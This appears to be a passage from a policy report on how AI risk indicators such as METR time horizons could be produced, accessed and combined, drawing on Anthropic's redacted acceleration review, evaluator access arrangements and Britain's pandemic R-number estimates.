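METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, as well as the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and to publish its main conclusions about risk.

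Readers got the conclusion, the benchmark analysis and a list of what was missing. METR acknowledges in the opening of the assessment, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. A second team with the same files might therefore have reached a different estimate, such as 1.5.

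Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR.

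This argument is serious and would apply to almost any good evidence on the question. To show why a company is speeding up, an evaluator has to show what the company is doing differently, which its competitors would like to know. Confidentiality will therefore be a recurring problem for this indicator, whoever produces it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned about the consequence some weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which argued that nobody can develop safety standards while the public has to rely on opaque judgement, especially in a field with no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

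Even with the redactions, the public learned something from the review that it could not have learned otherwise. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the effect might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the indicators implied 1.97.

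The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered because a threshold was involved. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and thought it plausible that the company had already passed its own early-warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public report could not have known how close the judgment was.

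### The terms that evaluators work under

METR's rights at Anthropic have varied from one review to the next. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a report from February 2026, drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that second review, but it redacted nothing. In the R&D review, METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic's redactions removed most of the best evidence. METR had probably seen far more there that was worth hiding, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a company has been.

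The terms have since improved after some argument. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. McCandlish described this arrangement as separate from the acceleration study, which had begun well before it.

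*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

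This is the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is in the lowest tier for now. An official series would need at least the middle tier, because a statistical agency that published only with the approval of the businesses it surveyed would soon lose its reputation.

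Technical safeguards can let an evaluator run some tests without either side revealing its secrets. A developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, and an evaluator doesn't want to reveal its questions, since the developer could train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini. Hardware checks and restrictions on what each side could read kept the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

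Google still controlled part of the system that both sides had to trust, and AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence instead of publishing a score. But the design would suit a repeated indicator, such as one based on DualChem's secret questions. It is less useful for internal records, because encryption cannot establish whether a company has honestly counted the computing it uses for safety.

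### Government access and the White House accord

AISI also depends on developers' goodwill. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI had used Mythos and Fable before their release, but in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that when Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about this in the Commons, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also be a source of solutions. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, who like Burnham did not dispute the report, said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

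Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, AISI could not require it to provide access. Losing access to even one model can seriously affect a series of estimates. AISI's trend charts show the best result so far, so if the strongest model is missing, the line stays flat until another developer catches up or the model goes on sale. The American government could cause the same gap by restricting what its companies may share with foreign bodies, and AISI, as a British institute, could not overrule it.

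The United States has so far relied on companies' promises. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that they agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord signalled that the government did not plan to regulate for now.

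The companies' promise to monitor capabilities is close to what an official indicator needs, but they could keep it without using the same method as each other or showing anyone the results. They also choose their own evaluators. A promise to use an outside evaluator means little unless the evaluator has enough time, and NPR found that many don't. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit that tests models, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

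Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only a legal mandate would change this. No such mandate exists. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

### Legal powers in health and statistics

Governments solved much of this problem by law in public health and economic statistics. In England, the Health Protection (Notification) Regulations 2010 require a doctor who suspects that a patient has a listed disease to tell the local authority within three days, or within 24 hours if the case is urgent. The doctor doesn't have to wait for a test result, so the authorities hear about an outbreak early and accept some false alarms. Laboratories must also report the organisms they identify. Ministers added Covid-19 to the list in March 2020.

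Mandatory disease reporting doesn't depend on whether a hospital wants its cases counted, but it works partly because doctors broadly agree on what measles is. Developers and regulators have no comparable agreement on what counts as an AI incident. Somebody would have to define the term before reporting became mandatory, or nobody could compare the resulting numbers.

British statisticians can also compel businesses to provide data. Under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947, a business that ignores a compulsory survey commits an offence and can be fined. The Digital Economy Act 2017 also lets the UK Statistics Authority require public bodies and larger businesses to hand over data they already hold. The law makes it a crime, with some exceptions, for statisticians to disclose information that identifies a person or company.

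An arrangement in which companies must hand over data and the agency keeps it secret would be harder to set up for frontier AI, because there are so few developers. Suppose three of them report spending 6%, 9% and 12% of their research computing on safety, and an agency publishes only the average, 9%. The first company can subtract its own figure and work out that the other two add up to 21%. If it can estimate one of them, it can estimate the other. Statistical offices normally withhold figures that rest on so few businesses. An AI agency would have to publish rough ranges, delay the figures until they had lost their commercial value, or get the companies to agree to disclosure.

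A power to collect data also doesn't give anyone outside government access to the data. In February 2024, two and a half years after UKHSA took over the R estimates, it was still trying to sign data processing agreements, which set out how a university may handle the agency's data, with the universities whose researchers advised it. The aim was to prepare for the next emergency. The minutes of SPI-M (2024), the standing advisory group that many of the pandemic modellers belonged to, record that responses from the universities had been limited. The secretariat asked members to help it find the right data governance staff at their own institutions.

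The universities were causing the delay at that point, apparently through ordinary bureaucracy, even though the academics on the committee were among the country's leading epidemic modellers and had every reason to want the data. A government that plans to use volunteer academics to estimate AI risk indicators in a crisis should sign data-access agreements beforehand and expect AI companies' lawyers to take longer than a university's.

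### Whether dependable data requires a state body

An estimator doesn't have to be a state body to get dependable data for indicators that need only released models. METR and Epoch have kept such series going without any legal powers, and no developer can easily stop them. The evidence above gives some support to the claim that only a state body can get dependable data for indicators that need more access.

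Being part of the state has not been enough to get access to unreleased models and internal records. METR, a nonprofit, read Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks in the same autumn that AISI reportedly could not test the company's latest model. Anthropic decided how much access each received. METR's access was deeper but hardly more dependable, since it covered only one company and METR would need that company's consent to repeat the work.

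Government statisticians also have trouble getting data when they have to rely on consent. Britain's Labour Force Survey is voluntary for households. Its response rate fell below 20% in 2023, and that October the Office for National Statistics suspended its headline estimates from the survey.

Legal compulsion makes the larger difference, and in practice legislatures give that power mostly to public bodies. Those bodies can let outside researchers do some of the analysis. Under the Digital Economy Act, accredited researchers from outside government can work in secure settings on data from which officials have removed names and other identifying details. Staff check the results before releasing them. An AI agency with a right to developers' records could let university or nonprofit teams work on them in a similar way. The teams still couldn't publish everything, but the company that supplied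 the records would no longer decide what to withhold.

A British power of this kind would have limited reach. Parliament can impose duties on companies that do business in Britain, but the most important records and unreleased models belong to companies based in the United States, and a developer could respond to an unwelcome demand by delaying its product launches in Britain. An American law would be much harder to avoid. CAISI is the obvious body to hold such a power, though for now it tests unreleased models only under voluntary agreements.

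## How estimates are calculated and combined

Two teams with the same access to a model can publish different numbers, because an estimate depends on which tasks they include, which people they time on those tasks and where they start the trend line. These choices are easiest to see in METR's time horizon estimates, because METR has published its method in detail and outsiders have reworked it.

### From timed tasks to a doubling time

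METR starts by measuring how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password, take a person about a second, and the longest take around 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, covering most of the tasks. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

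Next, 13 models attempted each task about eight times. Every run counted as a success or a failure, so a model that got most of the way through a hard task usually scored zero. For each model, the researchers then fitted this curve:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses in its index. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and β that best match the model's record. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is where the same curve crosses 80%, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

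In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. On the same curve, the model would have had a 20% chance of completing a task that takes a person just under four hours. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can reliably do whatever a person does in an hour.

To estimate the trend, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope. For 2019 to early 2025, it was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. This means the horizon grew by a factor of 3.3 per year, with a range of 2.8 to 4.4.

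Kwa and colleagues have good reason to trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks were unusually easy for AI and every horizon came out twice as long as it should, the whole line would move up but its slope would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. They rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

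An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend line. If the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, METR would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and the newest models would look less capable than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The results also depend heavily on who the humans are. When METR tried the method on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained that code. A task that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes.

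Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons passed through this easier range around 2023 and 2024, which could explain part of the faster growth that Kwa and colleagues saw in 2024, but not growth since then, because horizons are now far above 30 minutes.

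Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, which makes claims about exponential improvement hard to interpret. Part of this objection doesn't apply to the time horizon, because people at least understand what an hour of human work is. But a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable, and there is even less reason to think it is twice as dangerous.

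### What AISI's revised doubling time means

A horizon that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) in a year. That factor is about 2.8 at AISI's original doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks, and about 5.9 at its revised doubling time of 4.7 months.

The difference is large enough to affect planning. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings. Models would reach eight hours around the end of 2028 at the older pace, and around August 2027 at the newer one. But by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of at least that length. Six tasks are a small sample, but a government that had planned around either trend would have been unprepared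 for this result.

AISI tested whether its 4.7-month figure depended on any one model. Leaving out models one at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or yearly growth between 7.6 and 5.3 times. The choice of starting date, which this test doesn't cover, seems to matter more. AISI's trend starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 212 days for their whole period and 104 days from 2024 models alone. Lyptus Research's doubling time for cyber tasks was 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024, according to The Decoder.

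A trend estimated over a short window shows a change of pace sooner, but it is based on fewer models and is more easily distorted by chance. No single window length is correct, but an official producer could at least choose its window before seeing the newest results. It could also publish the long-run trend beside the recent one, to avoid suspicion that it picked the more alarming or the more reassuring of the two.

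Estimates also depend on which tasks are used and how they are timed. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimated rate of progress rose a lot, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its cyber tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest, so more accurate times could change its trend too.

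### When models stop failing

The curve can locate a horizon only if the model fails some of the time. If the model solves nearly every task, which is called saturation, the data show that the horizon is long but put almost no upper limit on it.

A perfect score on six long tasks is consistent with a wide range of true success rates. A model with a true rate of 61% on such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six (0.61^6), and a model with a true rate of 95% would have about a 74% chance. Repeating the same six tasks doesn't help much, because the uncertainty is mostly about how the model would do on other tasks of that length.

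In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Those two ends are more than three and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 hours or about 20. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

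A noisy estimate can mislead even the people who know it best. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her prediction already seemed much too conservative, though she didn't take the estimate literally. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Results from the two sets aren't strictly comparable, but her January prediction now looks fairly accurate.

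Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued in May that METR's tests had run out of room only at the 50% success level, and still had plenty at 80% or 95%. He is partly right, because an 80% horizon is shorter and so falls in a range where METR has more tasks and models fail more often. But a higher threshold doesn't help when a model succeeds every time on the longest tasks available, as happened at AISI. AISI had already chosen 80% and capped the number of tokens to keep success rates down. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate horizons.

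The obvious solution is longer tasks, but people have to be timed doing them first. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks at more than a million dollars. At METR's minimum rate, those 3,200 hours would cost only $160,000, so the larger figure is based on hiring much more expensive specialists. A government could afford even a million dollars, but time may be a harder constraint, because a task that takes months to prepare may be too easy by the time it is ready.

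METR extended its tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. They also included tasks that need judgement and that no computer can mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No single horizon can sensibly cover both kinds of work, because a model might have a horizon of 27 hours on programming tasks with checkable answers and no meaningful horizon for designing an evaluation.

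Kwa and colleagues had seen an early sign of this in their original study. They gave each task a "messiness" score out of 16, based on features such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while they thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but were improving at a similar pace on both.

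OpenAI's internal figures suggest a much shorter time horizon than METR's estimate. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Fitting METR's curve to these numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The calculation is crude, since it uses only two points per month, but the October figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The doubling time, about five months, is fairly similar to METR's.

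The same two curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. Ramez Naam makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues that reliable performance on real work is improving far more slowly than the well-known charts suggest. The 80% figures are weak evidence because they are extrapolated far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. Still, a government that wants to know how soon AI could take over research would be unwise to rely on the test-based horizon alone. The test may be a better guide for cyberattacks, since a computer can usually check whether a break-in worked, but defended networks are messy too.

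### From an indicator to a risk estimate

To estimate the probability of a harm from a horizon, analysts have to describe how the harm would come about and quantify each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe how this might work for AI. The methods come largely from nuclear engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the probabilities. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its possible causes. An event tree starts from a first event and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails.

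Here is an event tree for the harm imagined earlier, an AI-run attack that closes a British hospital for a week. All the numbers are invented. Suppose attackers with a model without safeguards make 40 serious attempts a year. They gain a foothold in 20% of attempts, and the model completes the intrusion in 50% of those cases. Defenders fail to stop 25% of those intrusions in time, and 10% of the remaining intrusions close a hospital for a week. Each attempt then has a 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.25%, probability of causing a closure. Over 40 attempts, the chance of at least one closure is 1 − 0.9975^40, or about 9.5%.

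AISI's tests mainly help estimate the 50%. If models improved until they completed every intrusion, the risk would rise from 9.5% to about 18%. The other four numbers would have to come from incident records, where there are any, and otherwise from expert judgement. If the experts overestimated each of the four by a factor of two, the true risk would be about 0.6%, and if they underestimated each by the same factor, it would be about 80%. Errors usually cancel to some extent, but even if they were independent, a typical range would be roughly 2.5% to 33%, and better measurements of the model would do little to narrow it.

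Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the wrong result if the analyst overlooks how the steps affect each other. A model that can finish an intrusion unaided is probably also better at hiding from defenders. If defenders failed against such a model half the time instead of a quarter of the time, the risk in the example would nearly double. Bayesian networks address this by letting the probability of each step depend on earlier ones, and analysts can update them when a new test result or incident comes in. However, experts have to supply many more numbers, such as the chance that defenders fail at each level of model ability.

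Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated numbers are hard to get from experts. An expert is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters can learn to be well calibrated because they find out the next day whether it rained, but nobody can check a forecaster's record on AI catastrophes in the same way.

I think the most serious weakness comes earlier, in the choice of scenarios.

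Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a pump or valve may fail, but general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody listed in advance. A scenario missing from the tree in effect gets a probability of zero. A framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, described by Jackson and colleagues, tries to limit this problem by having assessors go systematically through a system's capabilities and the areas it could affect. It reports bands of risk and states its assumptions, which seems wiser than giving a single percentage. Readers who doubt an assumption can then substitute their own.

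### Combining several groups' estimates

Groups that work separately will usually get different answers, so a government that wants one number has to combine them. Estimates of a disease's reproduction number, R, show how much the method can matter.

Suppose three groups estimate R at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 (invented figures). With equal weights, the combined estimate is their average, 1.03, and the epidemic appears to be growing. But suppose the groups also report standard errors, which measure how uncertain each estimate is, of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. Inverse-variance weighting gives more influence to the more precise estimates:

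combined R = Σ(*R*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ²) / Σ(1/*s*ᵢ²)

where *s*ᵢ is the standard error of group *i*. The weights 1/*s*² are 400, 400 and 44, so the third group counts for about a ninth as much as each of the others. The result is 0.96, and the epidemic appears to be shrinking.

Other reasonable choices include the median, which is the middle estimate, and a random-effects calculation, which assumes that the groups' estimates differ by more than their stated errors can explain. The random-effects calculation adds this extra spread to every group's variance, which makes the weights more equal.

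| Method | Combined R | 100 infections become, after five rounds of transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.03 | 118 |
| Median | 1.00 | 100 |
| Random effects (DerSimonian–Laird version) | 0.98 | 91 |
| Inverse variance | 0.96 | 83 |

The 95% range is about 0.92 to 1.14 with equal weights and 0.90 to 1.03 with inverse-variance weights. Both ranges include 1, so the epidemic might be growing or shrinking under either weighting. A headline that gave only the central figure would leave out this uncertainty.

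Inverse-variance weighting is the best method if the groups' estimates are unbiased, their errors are independent and their standard errors are accurate. Epidemic models often don't meet the last condition. If a model leaves out a source of uncertainty, its standard error is too small and it gets too much weight. For this reason, *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number* (Maishman, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) preferred equal weights within a random-effects analysis. This approach gave wider combined ranges than standard inverse-variance weighting, and they probably reflected the uncertainty more accurately.

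### How well combined estimates have done

*Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R for the COVID-19 epidemic status in England* (2023), a study by British government and university modellers, examined the official estimate of R from April to December 2021, a period that includes UKHSA's takeover of the estimates. The consensus changed little when the modellers recalculated it with different weights and different numbers of models. They also found that models using several kinds of data made the result more robust than relying on one source would have.

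This is good evidence that England's figure did not depend on one group or formula, but weaker evidence that the figure was right. Nobody observes R directly, so the researchers had no true value to compare it with. If the models had shared a mistake, they would have produced a stable but wrong consensus.

Combining estimates can also hide important differences between them. Sherratt, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number*, estimated R separately from positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths in seven English regions between March and August 2020. The three estimates differed by amounts that varied by region and over time, seemingly because the data sources reflected different groups of people. Deaths were more sensitive to outbreaks in care homes, for instance, while positive tests could pick up spread among the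 young. Averaging the three estimates could therefore obscure an outbreak that was visible in only one of them.

A combined estimate can hide a worsening problem in one group. Suppose 10 of 100 current infections are in care homes, where R is 1.3, and 90 are elsewhere, where R is 0.9. The overall R is 0.94. After five rounds of transmission, total infections have fallen to about 90, but infections in care homes have risen to 37. Officials who saw only the combined figure would have been reassured, even though the danger to the most vulnerable people was growing.

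The best evidence that combining estimates improves accuracy comes from forecasts, because researchers can later check them. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models that had regularly forecast deaths, and a combined forecast, with the deaths that states reported between April 2020 and October 2021. The forecasts came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered them weekly from more than 90 research groups. The scoring rewarded narrow ranges but penalised ranges that missed the outcome.

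The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. The accuracy of individual models varied a lot from place to place and month to month, and only about two-thirds of them beat a naive forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level. The combined forecast still became steadily less accurate further into the future, and its errors at 20 weeks were three to five times as large as at one week.

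The Hub's experience also supports simple methods. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States* (Ray et al., 2023) found that an equally weighted median was a good choice when groups sometimes submitted wild forecasts and their past performance did not reliably predict their future performance. Giving more weight to the best groups helped only when some of them consistently did well.

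### Few producers and shared tests

The same gain is less likely for AI indicators, partly because they have far fewer producers than the Forecast Hub. *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found from past influenza and Covid-19 forecasts that a combined forecast needed more than three models to be reliably accurate, and that further models added less and less. Most AI indicators have only one producer, and cyber time horizons have two.

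The producers also share much of their method. If *n* groups each have a standard error *s*, and the errors of any two groups have a correlation ρ, the standard error of their average is

*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*)

If three groups each produce an estimate with a standard error of 10% and their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 5.8%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average has a standard error of 9.3%, and even averaging estimates from a hundred groups would reduce it only to 9.0%.

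Nobody has measured this correlation for AI indicators, but there is reason to expect a high one, because AISI and Lyptus both use METR's method and tasks that have a definite solution. If models do much worse on messy work, both will overstate what the models can do, and averaging 4.7 and 5.7 months won't reveal the error. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures have a similar problem because they all rely on programming and mathematics.

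Several teams can still usefully analyse one set of tests. Fithian and ErnestScribbler both found weaknesses in METR's estimates without running any new tasks. But their work can only correct the analysis. Finding out whether the tasks themselves give misleading results requires building different ones, which is slower and costs far more. A government with money for one more producer would probably learn more from a new set of tasks than from another analysis of METR's.

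It would also make sense to publish each group's result beside any combined figure. Averaging cyber, chemistry and self-replication into one score could hide a sudden jump in one of them, just as a national R can hide an outbreak in care homes.

The hardest difference to overcome is that the Hub's forecasts could soon be checked against what happened, while estimates of a time horizon, like estimates of R, cannot. Producers could partly overcome this by forecasting observable outcomes, such as the next model's success rate on a set of unpublished tasks or the share of real intrusions in which an AI model worked unaided. After a few years, they would have a record of which groups and methods had done well, and a reason to weight them differently.

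## How Britain moved its epidemic estimates from academics to government

SPI-M-O, a mainly academic group of volunteer modellers, was responsible for Britain's weekly estimates of R, the reproduction number, for 60 weeks. UKHSA, a government agency, then took responsibility for another 36 weeks. The change caused little disruption, largely because university researchers kept running most of the models.

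### From informal estimates to a weekly series

Epidemiologists began estimating R for the new coronavirus in early January 2020, using whatever data they could get from China. Freeguard's *The story of the R number* (2024) describes quick calculations that put R at 2 or more, meaning infections would at least double with each round of transmission. Data were so scarce that for a time the best source on cases, hospital admissions and deaths was an online repository run by a member of the public, who collected the figures from coronavirus websites.

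SPI-M-O first met about the virus on 27 January 2020 (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021, *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*). It reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives the government scientific advice in a crisis. At first the modelling groups compared their estimates of R informally and reported a position they could agree on.

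They began combining their results statistically around May 2020, according to *Chapter 5* of the *Technical report on the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK* (2022), a guide for future chief medical officers and scientific advisers. The weekly series started on 29 May. Each estimate was a range that combined at least three models, and often more than ten, with equal weight.

At the height of the pandemic, the modelling groups ran their models on Monday and submitted the results by spreadsheet on Tuesday. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (DSTL), a government agency with the necessary computing power, combined the results. It also scored each estimate's reliability from 0 to 3, based on the number of hospital admissions. The government published a warning beside any estimate that scored 0 or 1. On Tuesday afternoon the modellers discussed the results by video call, where a group with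 an unusual result might have to defend it.

The agreed range went to the full committee on Wednesday and then to SAGE for approval, and the government published it on Friday. If SAGE wasn't meeting, the government's chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer, who co-chaired SAGE, reviewed the estimates instead, as they did with a statement from SPI-M-O (2021) in early March 2021.

### Volunteers with a civil service secretariat

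SPI-M-O grew to around 50 modellers from universities and Public Health England (PHE), the public health agency that later became part of UKHSA. Graham Medley of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine was its academic co-chair. Angela McLean, an Oxford professor and chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, was its executive co-chair from late March 2020 and its most senior link with the government.

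Civil servants ran the committee's daily business. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues describe a secretariat of scientists who turned ministers' questions into ones that could be answered with a model, then translated the results into evidence for policy. In the first months, government departments had sent separate questions directly to individual members. From April 2020 all requests had to go through the secretariat, and Medley thought this worked much better.

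The secretariat also drafted the weekly consensus statements, and Medley checked that they fairly reflected the discussion, especially in how they described uncertainty. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), the Imperial College modeller's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, says that SPI-M-O walked a "hazy line" between being independent of government and governed by it. Every participant had approved the statements during the 2009 flu pandemic, but during Covid-19 only the co-chairs did, one of whom was a civil servant.

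The modellers were unpaid. Medley (2022) told the Inquiry in written answers, *Module 2*, that SPI-M-O "ran entirely on voluntary effort", for much longer than most members had expected when they volunteered. Ferguson had advised governments on epidemics since 2001 and reported receiving only travel expenses for his committee work (Ferguson, 2023).

Most of these people presumably still had university salaries, so "unpaid" means the government didn't pay them for this work. Medley wrote that the government seemed reluctant to fund the modelling directly because of concerns about independence. Members had to apply for research grants instead, then write progress reports on them during the emergency. McLean (2023) recalled that the government did pay some universities to release staff, but mostly in small amounts and late in the pandemic.

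The workload was heavy. SPI-M-O met more than 100 times before its last meeting on 23 March 2022. Ian Hall, a Manchester modeller, attended 100 of 104 meetings, according to a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Imperial alone had about 80 staff and students working on the virus in mid-March 2020, and still had the equivalent of about 20 full-time people working on it at the end of 2021. McLean admitted she had asked people for work without understanding how long it would take.

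She noted that the length of the pandemic had been especially hard on early-career researchers. Academic publishing probably made this worse. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues point out that scientific credit usually goes to the first group to publish a result, even though decision-makers also need other groups to check it. Running a tenth model of R every Monday could make the government's estimate more reliable but do very little for a researcher's career.

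McLean and Medley drew different lessons from the unpaid work. McLean saw the reliance on goodwill as partly a strength, and doubted people could have done much more if the government had paid them. Many had spent their careers preparing for such a virus and expected to have a voice. Medley thought SPI-M-O had depended too much on what members wanted to provide, and that directing them to particular questions would have improved the breadth and depth of its work, though perhaps not its quality.

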